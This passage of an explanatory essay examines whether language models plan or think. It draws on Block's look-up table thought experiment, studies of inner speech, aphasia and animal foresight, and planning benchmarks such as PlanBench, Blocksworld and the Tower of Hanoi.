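Block's estimate starts from a calculation by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences. Block assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. A smaller machine would store only one reply to each remark. The number of conversations would then depend only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, which reduces it to 10⁷⁵⁰.

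The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a larger estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He allows messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of the 10,000 most common words, which gives about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. Over 50 exchanges that comes to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations, although the paper gives the total as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so a table with a reply to each possible first message would not fit in the universe even if each reply took up one cubic Planck length.

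Block does not think the size matters. Behaviourists offered their definition as an account of what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. A definition of life would likewise fail if it implied that paper clips were alive, even if its critics had no better one.

### Whether the machine really lacks intelligence

McDermott questions the assumption, which most readers accept without argument, that the table machine is obviously stupid. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside conscious experience. The program runs in a loop, in which it reads a message, uses what it knows to choose a reply, and updates its knowledge. Compilers, which turn code into a form a computer can run, sometimes speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, or writing out several rounds in a row. Because the conversation lasts an hour and there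 are finitely many possible messages, a compiler could in principle unroll this loop completely and work out every reply in advance. The result would be Block's table, a vast list that gives a reply for each possible sequence of messages so far.

No one had to invent the replies, and the program's behaviour never changed along the way. McDermott asks when it stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer. He thinks people dismiss the machine because they imagine a clerk looking things up, when they should compare a person with the table as a whole. He concludes only that nobody can rule out the machine's intelligence in advance.

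This reply gives Block reason to be less confident, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. A series of small steps can remove a property even if no single step does, just as removing sand one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap. The compiler also shifts the work to before the conversation. The table benefits from that earlier processing, as the chess network benefits from learning from Stockfish's assessments. Block's idea of richness is too vague to settle whether such processing should count.

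The table machine does not plan when it speaks, whatever one decides about its intelligence. The original program may have looked ahead while the compiler was working out its replies, but during the conversation the table machine represents no goal and compares no alternatives.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

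The machine does behave oddly in some ways. It has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished, and it stops after an hour. If it stores one reply per remark, it will also repeat itself exactly whenever two interrogators type the same things, which is why McDermott says the judges must not compare notes. Block answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent, and that no human could keep up a conversation for 500 years either. These answers are fair, but they show how much the example depends on restricting the interrogator. A longer test would expose any particular table, although a bigger table could in principle pass that test too.

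### How long a real machine could keep it up

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. But he argues in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) that behaviour can still be extremely strong evidence of intelligence, because any real machine has limited storage.

English carries roughly five bits of information per word, and people speak at about 200 words a minute, so speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. Each further second therefore multiplies the number of conversations a table must cover by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. If a machine has *N* bits of storage and needs only one bit per conversation, it can last for *t* seconds:

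*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber took the capacity of the universe to be 10¹²⁰ bits, raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe, and still found that less than a minute of conversation would expose a memorising machine. He also allowed for the time a signal needs to cross the machine, since a reply stored light years away would arrive too late.

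| Storage available | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, at one bit per cubic Planck length | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but only storage close enough to reply in time | 27 seconds |
| As above, with a stricter limit based on surface area | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at one bit per cubic Planck length | 23 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

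A machine that can talk sensibly for five minutes about anything must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. Shieber uses sampling to infer this general capacity from a few good conversations. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 out of 100 land in the red, the red area probably covers more than half the board. If a system replies sensibly in more than 750 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, Shieber's formula puts the chance that it could manage fewer than half of all possible conversations below one in 10²⁷.

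However, real tests do not sample at random. In most of Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators made small talk, which covers only a narrow and predictable part of what people can discuss. Shieber's calculation also rules out nothing except memorisation. Block imagines a computer that works out what someone would say by simulating every particle in their body. It would not need exponentially more storage for longer conversations, and in his view it arguably would not be thinking either.

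Tim Maudlin gives a similar answer to the size objection in the discussion below the Daily Nous report. He argues that once the table has shown that an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, how large such a system must be is an open question. He regards language models as proof that it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

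### Are language models look-up tables?

Philosophers now often call Block's machine "Blockhead". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating the suspicion that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a default that researchers try to refute with evidence. They take the method from comparative psychology, where researchers following Morgan's Canon do not credit an animal with a sophisticated ability if something simpler explains its behaviour. For a language model, the simpler explanation is retrieval from memory.

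The hypothesis is easy to reject if taken literally. Google's PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. At 16 bits each, they hold about 5.4 trillion bits. By Shieber's formula, that is enough for a complete table covering only two and a half seconds of talk.

Partial memorisation is a more serious possibility, because people ask many of the same questions repeatedly. The training data include a large part of the internet, and networks can memorise on a huge scale. Networks have learned labels that researchers assigned at random to millions of items, even though no general principle could predict them. If a model's training data contained the questions in a test, its score may mean as little as that of a student who found the answer key online. Researchers call this problem data contamination.

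Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can flexibly combine patterns from their training data to produce something new. But GPT-4's trouble with disguised planning problems suggests that a model may still recall some answers instead of working them out, so researchers have to test the null hypothesis separately for each ability.

Ruling out that a model looks up stored answers does not establish that it has the ability in question, because it could be doing more than lookup without planning. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, discusses shortcuts, which are rules that work on a standard test but fail when conditions change. An image classifier may seem to recognise cows until it is shown one that isn't standing on grass. The language model BERT did about as well as people on a test of language understanding, but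 very poorly on a version with slightly different wording, because it had been relying on keywords that happened to go with the right answers. BERT had learned a rule and was not simply looking up stored answers, but the rule had little to do with understanding.

Bonard thinks that finer-grained tests can meet Block's objection. Besides checking final answers, researchers can measure response times or damage part of a system and see what happens. Response times alone would not expose a sufficiently thorough table. McDermott points out that its designers would have to store the timing of each reply anyway, so that Aunt Bertha took longer over a hard division than an easy sum. Evidence from inside the system is harder to fake this way. Van Duijn and colleagues note that researchers can now study what information a language model encodes and how it uses that information, as well as how it behaves.

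### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, *Nature*, 2026) relies mainly on behaviour, as people do when they judge one another. Chen and colleagues hold that no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates.

Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, reports that they divide the evidence into tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They hold that language models have reached both. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make, so they do not demand it of machines. They also argue that general intelligence does not require several traits that people associate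 with it:

| Trait | Why Chen and colleagues consider it inessential |
|---|---|
| Perfection, or mastery of every field | No individual human has either |
| Human-like architecture | The human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture |
| A body | People would credit an alien who spoke to us only by radio with intelligence |
| Autonomy | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
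| Learning from few examples | A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year |

Autonomy is most relevant to long-horizon planning. If an oracle can have general intelligence, an intelligent system need not set its own goals or pursue them for weeks. It might still need planning to answer some questions, such as how to organise a move to another city. Inner speech seems even less necessary on this view, since a different architecture might do without it.

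Some of the replies concern these exclusions. In the comments on the Daily Nous report, Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and that the oracle comparison does little to answer this. Daniel Story notices a tension with their own definition, because if the cognitive tasks humans can do include controlling a body, the alien on the radio may be intelligent without meeting that definition. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply of February 2026, criticises them for slipping from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", but its deeper objection is to the question itself.

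Other critics object to relying on behaviour at all. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not test for all of them. Maudlin compares the problem to buying fruit. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

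In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and when we attribute intelligence to them, there is no competing explanation of their behaviour. Language models are artefacts with known operating principles, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, which Vannacci regards as a sufficient explanation of what they do. Establishing general intelligence would therefore require evidence that this mechanism alone cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

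The asymmetry is real, but Vannacci draws too strong a conclusion from it. We can know that training rewards a network for predicting tokens without knowing what the network computes to predict them. Bonard makes this point about an earlier model, GPT-3, which began with only the goal of completing text but might have developed intermediate goals because they helped it do so. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, likewise told Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. Vannacci's standard may also be impossible to meet. If neuroscientists explained a person's behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells, we would not conclude that the person had never planned anything.

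A more modest version of the objection still holds. Because language models learn from human writing, human-sounding deliberation is weaker evidence of a human-like process in a model than in a person. The objection applies less to success on a new and difficult problem, because a model cannot solve one just by sounding like someone who could. Such success supports Chen and colleagues on general intelligence, which they define by what a system can do, but it does not establish human-like intelligence if that means a similar process.

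### Two ways a behavioural test can go wrong

A system can pass a behavioural test without using the process the test is meant to detect. The extreme case is Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. More commonly, the test material was in the model's training data, or the model can pass by using a shortcut. A model may seem to plan when it is reproducing a plan that someone else worked out, or seem to have an inner monologue because it has learned the phrases people use when they think aloud.

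A test can also miss a process that is present, as when a person plays dumb. In a passage that Block quotes, Turing remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asks whether machines might think very differently from us. A thinking machine could then fail his game because it did not seem human. A model might also work out a sound plan but make a mistake in carrying it out, or compute intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore distinguish competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion).

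Changing a puzzle to rule out a memorised solution can cause a tester to miss real planning. The tester might make the puzzle longer or describe it in unfamiliar terms. A model that then fails may have had no plan, but it may also have lost its place on the two-hundredth move or misunderstood the new description. The tester therefore has to measure planning separately from the ability to follow instructions and carry out steps.

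## Evidence from people and animals: intelligence with little inner speech or short plans

People consider planning and inner monologue possible marks of intelligence largely because they notice both in themselves. If either is necessary for human intelligence, people who have little of it should struggle to think. Psychologists have studied people who report hardly any inner speech, and others who lost most of their language or much of their ability to plan because of brain damage. Biologists have tested whether birds, which have no language, can prepare for the future.

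### How inner speech develops

Young children often talk to themselves while they play, even when they are alone. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* contrasts two classic explanations. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought these children had not yet grasped how conversation works, and that the habit led to nothing further. Lev Vygotsky thought children use it to guide themselves, and that it never really stops.

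A child learning to tie her shoes has to remember the order of the steps, watch the right part of the lace and keep going until the knot holds. Many cultures have a rhyme for this, with rabbit ears for the loops, and by reciting it she gives herself the instructions an adult would otherwise give. In Vygotsky's account, children first say such things aloud, later mutter or whisper them, and finally say them silently. This inner speech simulates hearing oneself talk, and can guide the child in much the same way as speaking aloud.

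Buckner cites research in Vygotsky's tradition which found that inner speech peaks earlier in children who score higher on tests of intelligence and problem solving. The research also found that even adults use more inner speech on demanding tasks. The first finding is only a correlation, and brighter children may reach every stage of development sooner. Vygotsky's account also leaves open how much adults depend on inner speech once they have it.

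### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) looked for people who seem to use inner speech very little. They started with 1,037 students and online workers who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, including whether they work through problems as a conversation with themselves. They then recruited 47 people from the top of the inner speech scale and 46 from the bottom. The groups were similar in age and education, and the low inner speech group included two people with a doctorate or a law or medical degree.

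Everyone took four tests. In the first, they saw five written words one at a time and then typed them in order. In the second, they saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names rhymed. In the third, they alternated between adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next, in some rounds without any reminder of which to do next. In the fourth, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People take longer to tell two different cats apart than a cat and a dog, and Nedergaard and Lupyan wondered whether silently naming the animals contributes to the delay.

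| Test | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Did inner speech predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, out of 5 (unrelated words) | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes |
| The same, with words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 | Yes |
| Rhymes recognised, similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes |
| Rhymes recognised, different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes |
| Alternating sums without a reminder | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
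| Comparing silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

People with less inner speech were less accurate on the rhyming test but not reliably slower. Among participants who said they had talked aloud during the memory or rhyming test, the gap between the groups disappeared. Speech seems to have helped whether silent or audible, although participants chose whether to talk, and only 23 did so in the memory test. Others may have found substitutes for speech. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped a different finger for each of two kinds of task.

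The clear differences were thus on tests of words and their sounds. The groups did about equally well on the alternating sums, which come closest to planning because they require people to keep track of what to do next. But the sample was large enough to detect only medium or large differences, and no test lasted long or required a plan of several steps. Many people in the low group also reported some inner speech. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a 2025 commentary in Psychological Science, accepts the differences but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether.

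### Thinking after the loss of language

People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide a harder test. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of them. Some have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar, so they cannot put their thoughts into sentences or understand other people's. They can still do mathematics, reason about causes, work out what someone else believes, find their way around and make plans.

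The researchers who tested these patients checked that the damage had affected language and not just speech, because someone who can't move their mouth properly might still talk silently to themselves. Other patients lose some reasoning along with their language, but this does not show that reasoning depends on language, since the brain areas for the two are close together and one injury can damage both. People who reason well without language are better evidence, and researchers have described many of them.

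Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during something similar but meaningless, such as lists of invented words. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. The areas stay largely inactive during arithmetic, logic, working-memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. Other networks handle these tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might someday find a task that engages the language areas and that people with aphasia can't do, but say nobody has found one yet.

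Adults with aphasia grew up with language, so Vygotsky's followers could say that inner speech helped to build their abilities, which then survived without it. Deaf children born to hearing parents who know no sign language are a better test, because some of them spend years with little or no language. These children miss a great deal of information about the world, and some aspects of their reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. Language therefore appears to help thought develop but not to be necessary for it.

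Fluent speech also does not guarantee sound reasoning, even in humans. Some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but seem to have full command of their language, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, may have an intellectual disability but near-typical language.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, and rejects the conclusion that it is mainly for communication. This may be true of some thoughts, but the claim is hard to test until someone specifies which ones. Evidence from aphasia already rules out many of the obvious candidates.

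### What inner speech may add

More evidence supports the weaker claim that inner speech helps people control and combine their thoughts. Buckner describes experiments by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues on how people regain their bearings, which may require combining the shape of a room with a landmark, as in "left of the blue wall". Adults did worse at this when they had to keep repeating unrelated sentences, which occupied their inner speech. Children who could produce such phrases were better at combining the two kinds of information.

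Fedorenko and colleagues say that evidence from aphasia counts against the idea that people need language to combine information from different domains. This evidence is compatible with the results of experiments that keep inner speech busy, because healthy adults may usually use inner speech to solve a problem that people with aphasia can solve without it. Repeating sentences may also distract people in ways that have little to do with language.

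Inner speech could be especially useful for keeping to a long plan. Buckner draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that words help people rehearse information, direct their attention and coordinate plans with less deliberation along the way. For instance, the woman who is moving to another city can repeat her start date to herself. But she could also write it on a calendar, so this benefit comes from having a stable record, which doesn't have to be inner speech.

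Buckner thinks a language model alone is a poor candidate for general intelligence, because it lacks lasting goals, memories that carry over between conversations and a workspace for imagining new situations. He proposes using one as a component of a larger system, where it could coordinate the other components by producing text that they can use, much as inner speech coordinates a person's other abilities.

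His main example is Inner Monologue, a robot system Google published in 2022. In one test, a person asked it to put every block in a bowl of a different colour. One component described the scene in English, and the language model chose a first step, such as moving the yellow block to the blue bowl. Another component then reported whether the step had worked, and the software added each report to the model's prompt. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, the model proposed finding a lighter one. The running text helped the robot in roughly the way the rhyme helps the child with the shoelaces.

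Another of Buckner's examples, Tree of Thoughts, combines written steps with search. The task is to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. The software had GPT-4 write several possible first steps, judge which could still lead to 24, and continue from the most promising five. GPT-4 solved 74% of the problems this way, compared with 7.3% without the software. The gain is hard to credit to inner speech alone, since the software also let the model compare alternatives and abandon bad ones.

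Current language-model agents work in a broadly similar way. On Buckner's view, a language model's text is like one faculty of a mind, so producing it would not be enough for human-like intelligence. A system whose parts communicated in some other way might not need it.

### How far ahead people look

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured people's search depth using a game a little like noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to memorise, but it is simple enough for a computer program to model how an individual plays.

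The program gives each position a quick score by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap for the fourth. It then searches possible continuations, starting with the most promising. Suppose one move scores 2.3 and another 1.8. The program first examines the opponent's replies to the 2.3 move, and if the best reply lowers the score to 0.3, it turns to the other move. It skips moves that look bad and sometimes misses a pattern, as an inattentive player would.

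The researchers adjusted these settings for each person until the program's choices best matched that person's moves. Search depth is the length of the best line of play that the adjusted program finds for both sides. A player's moves can reveal depth because someone who looks only one move ahead will walk into a trap that closes three moves later, while someone who looks further will usually avoid it.

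The program correctly predicted about 41% of the moves people made in new positions, far above chance. It also predicted, less accurately, how long they would take to move and which squares they would look at. These last two predictions matter because the method assumes that the player searches. A network that had learned to imitate a deep searcher, like the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's assessments, might get a high depth estimate without searching. Researchers who apply the method to language models face this problem.

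Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated search depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which is used for chess players, rose by an average of 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper search and 46 to better attention. Depth and attention also improved outside the laboratory, among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

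When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they looked further ahead but overlooked more patterns, and their results did not improve. Experts were also better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game, which may let them judge each position faster and so examine more positions. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. In this game the two seem to support each other.

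The estimated depth was usually between four and six moves, which is probably too high. People report looking less far ahead, and the program often keeps searching after it has effectively made its choice. It also plans the later moves more loosely than the first few. The finding that depth grows with practice is more reliable than the exact estimate.

Human search is therefore fairly shallow even in a game where searching deeper helps. People complete tasks with hundreds of steps by leaving most of the details until later, which fits Bratman's account of partial plans. If a machine had to search dozens of steps ahead to count as human-like, most humans would fail the same test.

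### When brain damage impairs planning

Clinicians often measure planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. It has three coloured balls and three pegs, which can hold up to three, two and one balls. The person moves one ball at a time, trying to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible.

Suppose the tall peg holds a red ball with a green one on top, the middle peg holds a blue ball, and the short peg is empty. The goal is to have green on the tall peg, blue on the middle one and red on the short one. The green ball is already on the correct peg, but it has to move so that the red one can get out. Someone who looks ahead will see that red has to go on the short peg, put green on top of blue, and finish in three moves. Moving green to the empty short peg first looks natural but leads to a solution in four.

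In 1990 Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a computer version of the Tower of London puzzle to 26 patients who had had part of a frontal lobe removed, and to healthy people of similar age and IQ. The patients needed more moves and found fewer perfect solutions. They thought for about as long as the healthy group before the first move but longer afterwards, which is consistent with starting without a complete plan. They could still reproduce a sequence of moves they had been shown, so they could carry out steps that they had trouble devising. However, they also did worse on a test of spatial working memory, which may explain some of their difficulty with the puzzle.

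Damage to the frontal lobes can disrupt longer tasks even more selectively. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe injuries who still did well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage. Yet all three had severe difficulty organising a handful of simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes, such as errands in a shopping street. They tended to spend too long on one task and neglect the rest.

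These patients show that people can keep a high IQ while losing much of their ability to organise their own activity. This could mean that intelligence does not require good planning, or that IQ tests miss an important part of intelligence because the examiner decides what to do next and when to stop. The patients' trouble in daily life supports the second reading. Neither study describes a person who could not plan at all, so they leave open whether intelligence requires some minimal ability to plan.

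Together with the research on aphasia, these cases show that the two proposed marks can occur separately, since some people can plan with little language and others plan badly despite good language. A fluent inner monologue is therefore weak evidence of planning, even in humans.

### Jays, ravens and tomorrow's breakfast

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether the birds consider what they will need the next day. Each jay woke up on alternate mornings in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. The researchers ground the food to a powder so that the birds could not store it. Then one evening they gave the birds whole pine nuts and access to both rooms, and the birds hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

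The birds had never been able to store food in these rooms before, so past rewards for storing it there cannot explain their choice. But they may just have tended to hide food where they had been hungry. A second experiment made this explanation less likely by providing breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog biscuits in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that did not usually supply it. This fits planning for a varied breakfast, but a built-in tendency to spread different foods around would produce a similar result.

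Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis replied in 2008 that such experiments did not establish human-like foresight. Storing food is also a specialised skill, and evolution may have equipped jays to do it well without giving them a general ability to plan. Few people would take a spider's elaborate web as evidence that it can plan unrelated tasks.

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University tested ravens on tasks unrelated to storing food. Five birds learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token with a person for a reward. Later, with the box out of sight, the experimenters offered the stone among several useless objects, and brought the box back after 15 minutes. The ravens took the stone about four times out of five and did similarly well with the token. They also succeeded after a 17-hour wait, and often passed up a small piece of food for an object that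 would bring a better reward later.

Critics argued that training could explain the ravens' choices. The stone and the token had repeatedly led to food, while the other objects had not, so a raven could have chosen them because it had learned to value them, without thinking about the box. In 2018 the ethologist Johan Lind simulated a simple form of this learning, in which objects gain value from the rewards that follow them, and found that it could reproduce much of the ravens' behaviour.

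A fairer test gives an animal several objects that have all been useful, but only one that suits the coming task. Markus Boeckle and colleagues reported such an experiment with New Caledonian crows in 2020. Each crow saw an apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows picked the right tool for the task and ignored tools that had worked on other tasks. Their choices are harder to explain by an object's general value. However, the birds had practised the sequence of events, and a crow could succeed by remembering which apparatus it had just seen.

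Recordings from inside the brain avoid some of these ambiguities because they can test the process behind a choice in a way that choices alone cannot. As van Opheusden and colleagues note, certain brain cells become active when an animal is in a particular place. When the animal stops to choose a path, the cells for places further along the possible routes can become active before it moves. This suggests that the animal represents where each route leads.

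If any of these animals plan, they do it without language, so inner speech is not necessary for planning. Planning would also not be sufficient for human-like intelligence, unless jays have such intelligence. If the simpler explanations are right, the experiments instead show how easily ordinary learning can look like foresight, even to researchers who are trying to rule out such learning.

### Comparing human thinking time with models' reasoning

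Some researchers have compared human thought with the written reasoning of language models by measuring how much effort each problem takes. Michalowski's *The cost of thinking* reports that Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about transforming coloured grids. They timed the people to the millisecond, but for the models they counted the tokens in the reasoning traces, because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware.

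Problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). Within a single type of problem, the correlation between human time and trace length averaged 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but it was based on only seven averages.

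A correlation like this does not show that people and models solve the problems in the same way. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any method, so two different methods can both take longer on the harder sum. Hu and Wang report that one critic, Dujmović, made the point by comparing a bird with a car, which both take longer to make a long journey than a short one but move in different ways. People and models might also slow down for different reasons. For instance, a person might linger over a problem that seems solvable, while a model might write more when it is uncertain.

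Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the MIT argument depends on a causal link that has not been established. Hu and Wang report that Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness.

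Hu and Wang tried the same setting on two models and found that it hardly changed the match with human times. This is weak evidence that the match is robust, because the setting also hardly changed the length of the traces. Their arithmetic results are more informative. The harder kind of sum produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Having to carry a digit reliably slowed people down when the numbers were written as numerals but not as words, and the larger model's traces showed the same pattern, which general wordiness would not explain.

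Hu and Wang also cite a study of smaller models trained to copy the traces of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. Models can evidently produce text that looks like careful thought even when it is less closely connected to the difficulty of the problem.

De Varda and colleagues have since defended their result as showing that people and models distribute effort similarly, without claiming that the two use the same procedure. De Varda told Michalowski that when models produce a trace, it is "as if they were talking to themselves". But he noted that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably happens in an abstract form that is not language. If so, the length of a trace could reflect the model's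 effort even where the words do not describe the computation.

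## Controlled tests on puzzles and long procedures

Written reasoning can look careful and still contain nonsense, so many researchers test planning with puzzles instead. A puzzle has fixed rules, so a computer program can check every move, and researchers can generate new problems of any difficulty. Puzzles also help researchers narrow down why a model failed. A model has to find a sequence of moves, keep track of how each move changes the position, and write the moves out correctly. Only finding the moves requires looking ahead. If researchers supply the method and the model still fails, it probably lost track of the position or made an error writing out the moves. In *LEAD* (2026), models also wrote down the position after each move, so that the researchers could tell a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the pieces were.

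### Blocks with familiar and disguised names

Early claims that language models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks, for which a model might already have learned a suitable plan. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and others, 2022) instead used problems from automated planning, the branch of computer science that writes programs to find plans.

In Blocksworld, the best known of these problems, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by lifting one uncovered block at a time. Suppose block C sits on A, with B beside them, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. Taking C off A and putting A onto B achieves half the goal, but A then has to come off again so that B can go onto C. Someone who looks ahead puts C on the table, B on C, and then A on B.

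A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names of the objects and actions, the kind of change that made GPT-4's scores collapse. Ordinary language models solved at most a few percent of these problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of 600 undisguised problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1-preview averaged 82 seconds per disguised problem, while a standard planning program solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

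Newer models have scored higher. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of disguised problems without help from a planning program, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across the paper's four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% and the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low score may reflect the test settings more than the model's abilities.

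PlanBench has also become too easy to show differences between the best systems, since its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and never need more than 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and any valid plan counted as a solution. The table shows the number of problems each system solved.

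| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program tested | 234 | 234 |

Recognising disguised puzzles explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised a puzzle by its structure, so training on similar problems may have helped it. But it never recognised four of the eight types, and it still solved 134 problems of those types, compared with 141 under their ordinary names.

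These results show that language models can solve planning problems, although the models use far more computing power than the planning programs. The results are weaker evidence of how far ahead the models look, because in Blocksworld Gemini often took every stack apart and rebuilt from the bottom. This method works for any arrangement, including the three blocks above, and needs little foresight.

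A lack of foresight has worse consequences in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a grid but cannot pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, fewer than any of the three planning programs tested. *SokoBench*, which uses simplified Sokoban puzzles, found that reasoning models performed worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

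### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then:

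*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, and since *M*(1) = 1, *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need 1,048,575.

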